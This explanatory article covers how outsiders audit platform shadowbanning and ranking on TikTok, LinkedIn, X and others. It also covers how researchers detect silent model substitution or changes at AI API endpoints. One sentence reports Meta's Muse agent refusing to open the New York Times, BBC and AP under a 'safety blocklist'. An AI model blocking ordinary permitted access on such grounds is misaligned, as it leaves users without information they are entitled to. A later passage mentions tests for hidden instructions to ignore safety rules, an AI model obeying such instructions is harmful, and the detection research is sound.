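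Eight academics tested these claims for Good Authority using more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). They counted new public posts containing "ice", "alex pretti" or "renee good" and compared them with posts containing "trump" or "epstein", and with posts containing two placebo terms, "recipe" and "oscar". An ICE agent had killed Renee Good earlier that month.

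The change of ownership had no large visible effect on posting. Three days later, at about the time of the reported outage, posts containing any of the terms fell almost to zero. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of political and non-political videos also fell sharply together, then began to rebound. A data centre failure would have affected everything at once, but a decision to hide criticism of the government would not have stopped people from posting about unrelated subjects such as recipes.

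Brown notes that the National Football League also had several videos with zero views, and suggests two reasons why the complaints were still mostly political. Many people were posting about Pretti because he had died the day before. People who already feared censorship were also more likely to notice missing views and tell others, while someone whose make-up tutorial got no views would probably not suspect censorship.

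The results for "alex pretti" are weaker than the others because only about a day of normal posting preceded the outage. The academics also acknowledge that TikTok could have suppressed a small number of posts, or only those that took a particular side, without changing the totals much. For example, if 60% of videos mentioning ICE criticised it and TikTok halved the views of one in ten of those, total views of videos mentioning ICE would fall by 3%, too little to distinguish from normal daily variation. Heavier suppression of one side would show up in the totals unless TikTok promoted the other side to compensate.

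The keywords could also have missed suppression of other topics. The academics had no access to private messages, where some users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein". A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had not changed its algorithm since the new investors took over. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, told NPR that outsiders could not verify this. He said they would notice if TikTok stopped showing all political content, but would find it "nearly impossible to detect subtle changes".

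The outage is therefore a convincing explanation for the collapse of 25 January, but it doesn't show whether the new owners also changed the ranking in subtler ways. The academics also warn that false accusations can make real suppression more tempting, because a company that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by suppressing content. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend".

### Which evidence is strongest

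Five kinds of evidence can help an auditor choose between explanations. From weakest to strongest, they are placebo comparisons, timing, reversal, dose and randomisation. This order assumes the studies are otherwise equally good, since a placebo comparison based on thousands of accounts can easily be stronger evidence than a randomised test of six.

A placebo comparison rules out causes that affect the whole platform. Whether it rules out other causes depends on how closely the placebo resembles the suspected topic. "Recipe" is a good placebo for detecting an outage. But if TikTok had demoted videos of the Minneapolis shootings under a general rule against graphic violence, recipe videos would have been unaffected, and the demotion would have looked like political censorship. An auditor would need to compare the shooting videos with equally violent videos that had no political significance.

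Precise timing rules out many slower causes, such as an audience gradually losing interest. It can also refute an accusation if the drop began before the supposed decision. The auditor should choose the date to test before looking at the data, because most falls in reach will follow some suspicious event. Timing is least useful when several things happen together, as they did on TikTok that week.

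A reversal is more informative because it tests whether reach recovers when the suspected cause goes away, as well as whether it fell when the cause appeared. When Twitter switched off the faulty search filter, the missing accounts returned to the suggestions. This confirmed that the filter had removed them, but it didn't explain why Twitter had built it that way. A company may also lift a deliberate penalty as soon as journalists ask about it, which looks just like repairing a fault from outside.

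Users can sometimes produce reversals themselves, for example by adding and removing a link in their profile. Repeating the change makes coincidence less likely. If reach would otherwise be equally likely to rise or fall each time, it has a 1 in 64 chance of moving in the predicted direction six times in a row.

A dose-response test checks whether more of the suspected cause produces more suppression. An auditor who thinks a filter penalises hashtags could post similar texts with 0, 3, 6 and 12 hashtags. A steady decline in reach would suggest a gradual penalty, and a sudden drop at six would suggest a threshold. Any rival explanation then has to account for the whole pattern, not just one difference. If the rule is general, the pattern should also be the same for accounts on both sides of a dispute.

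Dose evidence is weaker when the auditor only observes it, as a study of Bluesky illustrates. Bluesky is a social network where anyone can publish a custom feed with its own ranking rules. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They found 64,853 sets of posts by different authors that had identical text and appeared within two hours of each other. The sets came from 250 feeds and were mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

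In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was not. The difference was related to the author's history on that feed. Wang and Singhal scored each copy as 1 divided by its rank, or zero if it was missing. Newcomers, whose posts had not appeared in the feed before, scored 0.061 lower for the same text, which is about the score of a post in 16th place. When a newcomer was compared with an author who had appeared before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even newcomers with more followers than the other author lost 74% of the comparisons.

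Authors with more past exposure on a feed also got more exposure for their next post. This result is less certain, because its p-value was 0.078 after correction for multiple tests.

A general rule that favours authors who have done well before would place a newcomer's post below an identical one from an established author. A feed that accepts posts only from a list of approved accounts would have the same effect. In either case, newcomers might well think that the feed had singled them out. Wang and Singhal held the wording constant but could not randomly assign authors' histories, so other differences between the authors may explain some of the gap.

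Randomisation removes this problem, as it did in King and colleagues' experiment on Chinese websites. The auditor can also separate a rule about content from targeting of people by varying the two independently:

| What the auditor varies | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same kinds of account | Certain words lose reach, whoever posts them | A general rule about content |
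| The account's apparent identity, with the same wording | Accounts of one identity lose reach | Different treatment of people, or a different response from readers |
| Both | Certain words lose reach only when people of one identity post them | A rule that the platform or its users apply unequally |

Even a randomised experiment shows only which feature changes a post's reach, not why. If posts under women's names reach fewer people, the ranking system may be using the name, or it may be ranking those posts lower because readers respond to them less.

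### Women posting as men on LinkedIn

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn changed their profiles to look like men's, many because they believed a new ranking algorithm was showing their posts to fewer people. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, reports that Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours and that her views rose by 818% compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported a 220% rise in the number of people she reached.

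Other people got different results. Cass Cooper, who is Black, changed her profile to suggest a white man and then a Black man. In *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, Telford reports that Cooper's reach fell sharply after the first change and further after the second. Telford also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found men and women for whom switching made no meaningful difference.

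The trend followed a test by two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to publish the same post they did. Gallop's post reached 801 people, and one of the men's reached 10,408. Davis (2025), in *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*, adds that the women had more than 150,000 followers between them and the men had about 9,400. But the four accounts also differed in their past posts and how active their followers were. Identical posts also perform differently on Bluesky, so a single such comparison is weak evidence about gender.

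Several women changed more than their listed gender. Megan Cornish, whose views quadrupled within a week, had used ChatGPT to make her profile's language more "male coded". A woman who posted as "Michael" told Davis that she had also adopted a simpler, more direct style. Davis notes that some participants had not posted in a long while before this, and that joining a viral trend can itself attract attention.

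Chance would also have produced some dramatic results. Suppose 1,000 people make a switch that has no effect, and each compares one post from before it with one from after. If the natural logarithm of views varies between posts with a standard deviation of 1, views will at least triple for about 220 people, and for about 60 they will rise at least as much as Ferguson's did. For another 220, views will fall by at least two-thirds. If the people with the largest rises are the most likely to tell others, the published stories will mostly report rises.

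One result is too large for this explanation. Rachel Maron reposted material that had previously got fewer than 150 views, and the repost got 30,717. Under the same assumption, chance would produce such a rise about once in 12,000 comparisons. But viral posts are more common than the assumption implies, and interest in the experiments was high at the time.

LinkedIn denied that it used gender to rank posts. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, as saying that staff had checked a number of the members' comparisons and found that distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". Her statement gave no figures, so outsiders can't assess the check. She also said, correctly, that a side-by-side comparison of posts does not automatically imply bias.

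LinkedIn says it does use people's position, industry, network and activity. Hinchliffe points out that men's general advantage in business gives them an advantage on these measures too. This could explain a lasting gap between men and women, but not a jump after a woman changes only her gender setting, since her job and contacts stay the same.

When a woman changes her name or photo, readers' prejudice could also explain the result. Social Media Today notes that some participants changed only the gender in their settings, which should have made little difference to readers. Those tests are more interesting, but they still compared results before and after the change without a control.

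A group of volunteers could run a better test at little cost. Suppose 20 women each write two weeks of similar posts in advance, then toss a coin to choose the week in which they set their gender to male. They change nothing else, leave a gap between the weeks, and agree to publish every result. If the setting has no effect, the probability that at least 15 of the 20 reach more people in the week set to male is about 2%. A second group could also change their names and photos, which would help to show how much readers' reactions to a poster's apparent gender affect reach.

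### Effect and intent

Outcomes alone rarely reveal intent because a company can adopt the same rule for different reasons. Suppose a platform hides accounts that post more than 100 replies a day, and this affects 6% of one party's supporters and 2% of the other's. Managers may have chosen the limit to stop spam without considering politics. They may also have known about the imbalance and accepted it, or chosen the limit because of it. The platform hides the same accounts in each case, so evidence of motive has to come from other sources, such as internal messages or a whistleblower.

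Whether a rule treats two sides equally can reasonably be judged by whether it treats similar comments alike or by whether it removes a similar share of each side's content. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) cites research by Jiang, Robertson and Wilson that found moderation was generally unbiased after controlling for hate speech and extremeness. But hateful and extreme comments were more common in some political spaces, which can lead to the removal of a larger share of conservative content.

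A rule applied equally to both sides can still remove a larger share of one side's comments. Suppose a platform removes 20% of hateful comments and 1% of all others, whichever side they come from. If 10% of one side's comments and 5% of the other's are hateful, it will remove 2.9% of the first side's comments and 1.95% of the second's. An auditor who compares similar comments will find no bias, while one who compares overall removal rates will find that the first side's is about 50% higher.

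Controlling for behaviour can also hide bias. If the software that measures hatefulness mistakes one group's slang for hate, the adjustment will make the removal of that group's harmless comments look justified. Auditors should therefore publish results with and without the adjustment, and check by hand whether the software makes more mistakes about one group.

Twitter acknowledged that its faulty filter had an unequal effect. Ten of the 53 politicians' accounts affected belonged to Republican members of Congress. Monje said the rest belonged to campaigns and candidates from across the political spectrum, so apparently no Democratic member was affected. This imbalance is much weaker evidence of intent than it would be if the cases were independent. In that case, if each affected member were equally likely to come from either party, the chance of all ten being Republicans would be about 1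 in 1,000. But politicians in the same party share many followers, so a filter that judges accounts by their followers would tend to hide them together.

Dorsey (2018), in *Testimony of Jack Dorsey*, told a House committee that "even a model created without deliberate bias may nevertheless result in biased outcomes". In his spoken statement, he said that Twitter's filter had worked unfairly. Asked about its partisan impact, he agreed that it "was not impartial", but he did not concede that Twitter had intended this. Twitter's quick withdrawal of the filter is slight evidence against intent, although the bad publicity gave the company a reason to withdraw it either way.

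Unintended effects can still do serious harm. A political candidate who disappears from search suggestions shortly before an election loses potential voters whether or not anyone intended it. Job seekers can also be harmed unintentionally. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. They argue that even a disparity of a few percentage points can have lasting consequences for thousands of people.

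Auditors can measure a disparity in how a platform ranks groups without knowing anyone's motives. In 2019 LinkedIn described a method it used to keep the proportions of men and women near the top of search results close to their proportions among all matching candidates. If a fraction p of the candidates are women, the first k results should include pk women, rounded up or down. If 30% are women, for example, the first 25 results should include seven or eight women.

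Behzad and colleagues collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, without LinkedIn's permission. In many searches, minority groups appeared less often near the top than their share of the candidates would predict, and there were disparities between men and women within the first 100 results. The researchers had to infer gender mostly from first names, and these inferences matched their own reading of profiles 95% of the time. They could see only people within three steps of their own contacts. They caution that some disparities in the top ranks may be impossible to eliminate.

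LinkedIn's method also shows why a promise to ignore gender doesn't guarantee equal results. The company had to take gender into account to correct an imbalance between men and women in its recruiter search.

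## Checking outside findings against platform records

Outsiders can rarely check whether they were right about hidden suppression, because platforms don't share the records that would show it. For example, nobody outside Twitter knows how many of the accounts that Jaidka and colleagues counted as shadowbanned were penalized according to the company's records. The few existing comparisons with platform records suggest that people who merely suspect a ban are usually wrong.

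### Suspicion and actual status on Reddit

Reddit, a site of user-run forums, sometimes shadowbans an account, hiding everything it posts from everyone else. Users can check for this by posting in the forum r/ShadowBan, which automatically approves banned users' posts that would otherwise be hidden. A bot replies to tell each user whether the account is shadowbanned and which of its recent posts are gone.

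Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, treated every post on the forum as a suspicion of being shadowbanned. In the decade after the forum opened in 2011, 52,539 users made 94,173 such posts. Only 3,247 of these, or 3.4%, came from users who were shadowbanned.

The researchers call the other 96.6% false, which is a little harsh. A user still counts as wrong if moderators silently removed some of their posts without banning the account, even though the user was right that something was hidden. Some people probably posted out of curiosity, and anyone who posted repeatedly is counted each time. The figure also covers only total bans. No comparable records exist for demotion, so the share of correct suspicions about demotion could be higher or lower.

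The team also asked 500 users who had posted on the forum in 2021 why they suspected a ban. The most common sign, cited by 16%, was less engagement than they expected. Only 2.7% said their profile was invisible to someone else or in a private browser window. An invisible profile is much better evidence of a ban, but the study does not report whether the users who cited it were right more often.

Such a low rate makes testing more useful. Suppose 3.4% of the people who ask are banned, and a checker flags all of them but also 1% of the others. By the earlier formula for false alarms, a failed test would raise the probability of a ban from 3.4% to 78%.

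### X's "Under the Hood" page

In August 2026 X began letting some users download a file of the labels its systems had applied to their account and posts in the previous calendar month. According to Social Media Today, the company said it wanted people to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach".

The file describes each label and its effect, and gives the number of posts affected. Roboin Blog's file covered 383 posts from July. X had labelled two of them as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the account. The spam label's name includes "high recall", a term for a detector that catches most spam but also flags more innocent posts. The account itself had no labels. A search or reply test would probably have found nothing wrong with the two posts, so the file can reveal a kind of suppression that outside tests miss.

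In September, X began to show restrictions made under local law and the country that requested them, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026). On 30 October, it began to identify the individual posts that carried a label, but only when fewer than 5% of the account's posts that month carried that label, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

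Under this rule, someone who posts 400 times a month can see which posts X labelled if there are 19 of them, but not if there are 20. Someone who posts 20 times a month can't identify even one labelled post. The most heavily restricted accounts therefore get the least detail. The rule may hinder spammers, but it also prevents innocent users from seeing which posts were labelled when a filter wrongly labels many of them.

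The page is open only to accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month, so an auditor can't use it to check how X treats newly created test accounts.

A file with no labels doesn't prove that an account has normal reach. X says on its help page that experiments and judgments about quality can also limit a post's reach. If the ranking model has learned to give low scores to posts with links, those posts may carry no label at all. The file also doesn't estimate how much a label reduced views, and X provides the file only on a "best-effort basis".

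Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these files with outside tests. Volunteers could easily produce one by running the search and reply tests every day for a month and then downloading the file for that month. If an account failed the tests but had no labels, either the tests were wrong or the file was incomplete. If an account had labels but passed, the tests had missed something. The main difficulty would be finding enough labeled accounts, because if X labels 2% of accounts, 1,000 volunteers would include only about 20 of them.

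### What published code can settle

X also published much more of the code behind its main feed that August, including the weights it gives to different signals. Keith Coleman, an X executive, said that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

X's published code lists the labels that make a post ineligible for recommendation, such as those for spam, violence, impersonation and hateful content. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found no label that clearly concerned political opinions. A "civic integrity" label can restrict a post to its author's profile after a user reports it, but X says it reserves this label for critical cases. The company still withholds its advertising code, systems outside the main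 feed, and details it thinks people could use to manipulate the rankings.

More importantly, outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised third-party audits of the code, but according to Begeek, X has not explained how it will choose the auditors or whether it will publish their findings.

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined an older release, from September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. In 13 places they reached a model, list or setting that X had not published. For example, the code combined predictions of likes, replies and other responses using 30 weights, but the release set every weight to zero, so readers could see which responses X predicted but not how it weighted them.

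Even so, the code contained general rules that an author could mistake for a personal penalty. By default, it multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer did not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post was a reply. A stranger's reply therefore kept 56% of its original score, though X may have used different values in practice.

The code also provides evidence about whether X favours paying subscribers, as Ye and colleagues suspected in their 2024 audit. The 2023 releases multiplied subscribers' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. The 2025 release dropped those multipliers but still gave the ranking model each author's subscription status. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how much difference this made.

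Reading code carelessly can also produce false findings. The 2025 release contained unused code left over from 2023, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who didn't check whether the feed still used those filters might have reported that X was suppressing its rivals.

### Mekić v. X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate and paying X subscriber, is the best-documented case of a user proving a restriction. In October 2023 he posted about an article he had written against a proposed European law on child abuse that he thought would allow mass surveillance. Soon afterwards, other users told him they couldn't find him, according to his account to Universiteit Leiden (2025).

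He asked X for his personal data on 13 and 15 October, and on 24 October, representing himself, he applied to a court in Amsterdam under a European procedure for small claims (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). On 14 November X told him that automated systems looking for posts associated with child sexual exploitation had restricted his account. X did not identify the post responsible or say that it had lifted the restriction until 12 January 2024, three months after the post.

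The other users were right that Mekić's account was hidden, but they couldn't have known why. X's explanation suggests that a filter against abuse material wrongly caught a post about a law against abuse, whereas someone judging by the timing might have concluded that X was punishing him for his politics. The explanation is plausible, although it comes from the company he was suing.

On 5 July 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam held that X had broken the Digital Services Act by hiding a user's account from search suggestions without telling him, and by failing to give users a single point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). The court also awarded him damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadowbanning under the Act's duty to give reasons, and the first award of damages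 under the Act.

In a separate case under data-protection law, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and the factors behind it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X also had to disclose information about Mekić's "reputation scores", his labels and Guano, a system that records the moderation actions taken on an account. X had a month to comply or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. It supplied some information in August 2024, but the dispute continued, and the two sides faced each other again in March 2025.

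An appeal court in Ghent, Belgium, also ruled against Meta over a shadowban. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* explains that Meta broke data-protection law by not telling the user about its automated decision-making. The user also relied on the right to freedom of expression. According to IRIS Merlin (2025), the court held that this right does not bind a private company directly but can affect how judges interpret the company's duty to carry out contracts in good faith.

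### What users and researchers can demand

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, on which Mekić relied, requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it restricts something for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. The statement must set out the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law the platform relied on and whether it used automation. A ranking system that gives everyone's links a low score doesn't restrict them on those grounds, so the platform doesn't have to notify anyone. The absence of a notice is therefore weak evidence that a post has had normal reach.

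Under European data-protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and for an explanation of significant automated decisions. The company normally has a month to reply. Each reply covers only one person, but auditors can ask volunteers on both sides of a dispute to make the same request and then compare the labels in the replies.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data that is not public. They must be studying risks to society as a whole, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, so a shopkeeper can't use Article 40 to investigate a drop in views. Researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets.

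Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers could ask X for data including the ranking weights it actually uses and the scores its model gives to matched posts when only the author's subscription status changes. The second request would amount to a test-account experiment without the noise of a live feed. The Act does not mention source code, but it does not rule out requests for it.

Article 40 also lets qualifying researchers collect public data from very large platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to data.

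### The legal risk of scraping

Researchers who don't qualify for official access often turn to scraping. In the United States, the computer-misuse law that worried Sandvig and colleagues in 2014 is now less of a threat to people who collect public pages. In 2020, in a case Sandvig had brought, a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. Two years later, an appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate it either.

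Companies can still sue for breach of contract, especially if the scraper logged in and so accepted the site's terms. Since late 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in a day without permission. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over research that used scraped posts. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but defending even a weak lawsuit can cost more than a small newsroom can afford.

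In Europe, data-protection law applies even to public posts, because they identify people and may reveal their politics or religion. Auditors need a lawful reason to collect these posts and should keep only what they need. The legal risk is generally lowest for public view counts collected without logging in. It rises when auditors use fake accounts, get around technical blocks or republish personal details. A platform can also close the auditors' accounts, as Facebook did to the New York University researchers in 2021.

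### Experiments that platforms run themselves

A platform can measure the effect of its ranking directly by switching it off for users chosen at random. Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed as a permanent comparison group. In a 2022 study, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, compared the reach of politicians' tweets among those users with their reach among users who had the ranked feed. In six of seven countries, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

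No outside audit could match this design, because random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, and Twitter's logs cover everything each group saw. But the result doesn't show why the difference arose. Pooling readers of all political leanings can create a misleading tilt, as the simulation based on Horus data showed. The two groups had also used different feeds for years, which may have changed whom they followed.

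Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials of hidden filtering on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 users, and Nextdoor hid offensive content from a random half of them. In the 2022 trial, it hid comments only after somebody had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as people published them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

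People visited, read and wrote about as much as before, and they did not write fewer offensive posts. The only other change was that the comments people saw in the second trial were slightly less toxic on average.

A filter can therefore work almost perfectly without visibly changing a platform's overall activity. In the second trial, users without the filter viewed about 1,700 posts for every offensive one, so hiding 95% of the offensive posts would reduce total views by about 0.05%. The two groups' post views had differed by 4% even before the filter began, so an outsider looking at totals could not have noticed the reduction. Nextdoor could measure the effect because its logs recorded which posts were offensive and who had viewed them.

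The trials don't show whether the filter treated authors fairly. Nextdoor randomised readers, not authors, and the study did not measure how much reach authors lost or whether the filter made more mistakes about some groups than others. To find out, the company could let people check a sample of the hidden posts without knowing who wrote them.

### Why company records need checking too

Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data. Grüning and Katsaros kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish. They have released their data and code, so other researchers can check the calculations, but not whether Nextdoor's logs were complete.

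Company records can have unintentional gaps, like the missing likes and follows in TikTok's files on Mosnar's test accounts. The team noticed only because it knew exactly what the accounts had done. Other auditors can check for such gaps by having a few accounts perform a known list of actions, requesting the accounts' records and comparing them with the list.

Labels can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Muse, Meta's AI agent, that appeared online in September 2026. When Muse could not open a website, the stated reason was a "safety blocklist", but the list included The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. If a platform reports that it restricted a post for "spam" or "low quality", an auditor should still check whether the label fits a sample of the posts that carry it.

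## Detecting unannounced changes to an AI model service

An AI model offered through an app or a programming interface (API) is in one respect easier to audit than a feed, because an auditor can send it the same question a thousand times. A feed is harder to test repeatedly because a post's reach depends on who is online and what else is competing for attention. But a model's answers vary even when the provider has changed nothing, so the auditor first has to measure how much variation is normal.

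### What a provider can change

Customers' software sends its requests to an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves a particular model. The model's name can stay the same while the provider changes any of these:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The provider may train the model further or swap it for a different one.
- Numerical precision. Storing each weight in eight or four bits instead of 16 makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse.
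- The system prompt, meaning instructions that the provider adds before the user's message.
- Decoding settings, which control how the software picks each word from the model's predictions.
- Routing, which determines which servers, or which model, handle a request.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term "version drift" for cases in which the model stays the same but the provider changes how the model is delivered. In their terms of use, providers reserve the right to make such changes. If they announce a change at all, they do so in documentation they can edit at any time.

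The clearest cases of model substitution come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. According to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same research found that 11 of 24 resellers' endpoints failed an identity check.

Some changes do not reflect company policy. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the AI model built into X, three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

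### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At zero, the software should always pick the higher-scoring token.

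Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the scores fluctuate. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a stable average (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

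The auditor measures this noise floor by repeating the query. Repeated queries serve the same purpose as twin accounts on a social platform and require far fewer resources.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a way to do this, which they called model equality testing. It works as follows:

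1. Send a set of prompts to the endpoint and to the trusted copy, several times each.
2. Compare the answers character by character, counting the positions at which they differ.
3. Check whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do.
4. Shuffle the source labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap that large.

The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. However, because it compares characters, it is sensitive to trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that it flagged one provider in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the test flagged the provider in 21% of trials.

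Their own test sends each prompt to the endpoint only once, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the audit. It has four steps:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts, taken from real conversations, to the endpoint.
2. Have the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times.
3. Score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are according to the trusted copy. The score averages the logarithm of each token's place in the copy's ranking of possible next tokens.
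4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's answer ranks among the copy's 100.

If the endpoint runs the same model, each answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. A statistical test then measures how far the ranks depart from this even spread.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that diverted between 0% and 100% of requests to a substitute, and averaged the test's detection rate over that range. For four-bit versions of three small models, the average was 39–64%, compared with 21–63% for model equality testing. For eight-bit versions it was 5–13%, and the 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate the test allows. The test detected secret instructions to ignore safety rules much more often, at 86–90%.

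The rank test found a difference from the reference copy in 96% of trials at one provider of a Llama model and 99% at another. When the researchers ran the model themselves on a different chip, the test found a difference in only 9% of trials. Both providers were therefore serving something different, but the test can't identify what.

### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can still check whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, two of the researchers who tested Twitter's bug explanation, helped develop two cheap ways to do this.

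The first, log probability tracking, uses the token probabilities that some endpoints return with their answers. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. After about ten repetitions before a given date and ten after it, the auditor calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. Shuffling the readings between the two periods shows how large S gets by chance.

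One letter is enough because most changes to a model's weights affect all of its predictions at least slightly. To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. A randomly chosen altered version produced a larger S than the unaltered model 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 67% for model equality testing and 88% for a quiz of 100 algebra questions. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for the quiz.

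An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a single endpoint. When the researchers monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months, they therefore counted a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four involved models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

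Nobody confirmed the 37 changes, so the number of false alarms among them is unknown. A change also doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. On one endpoint, for example, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text.

The main limitation is access to token probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. The test also uses only the first token, so it would miss a provider that simply made answers shorter at busy times.

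The second method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the answers. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a slight change to the model won't alter it. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied. Tiny fluctuations decide which one appears, and even a small change to the model can break the tie permanently. To use these "border inputs", an auditor takes three steps:

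1. Send many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers.
3. At regular intervals, send each of the five another three times and compare the new mix with the old one.

Several prompts are necessary because three answers to one prompt can easily agree by chance. If two tokens are exactly tied, one prompt gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, but all five prompts each do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

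On the researchers' altered models, the method scored 90% on the same measure as before, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The best alternative that also used only the models' answers scored 88% and cost $67. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 live endpoints.

A separate trial covering 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. This match is good evidence that the method detects real substitutions. The change was publicly disclosed, so it is not evidence of secrecy, although a customer who never read the changelog could easily have missed it.

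### Allowing for honest differences between providers

An endpoint can differ from the auditor's copy of a model even when the provider has not substituted another model, because honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. Rejecting the hypothesis that the two behave identically therefore rules out only one of many innocent explanations. The same is true of rejecting the hypothesis that a Twitter bug hit every account with equal probability.

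Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test a broader hypothesis: that at least one honest configuration of the advertised model could have produced the answers. Their reasoning is that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little in the same direction, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that look odd under any setting. The procedure is as follows:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each.
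2. Use a local copy of the model to calculate how improbable each answer is. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, and an answer's score is z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation.
3. Find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest setting would cause.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
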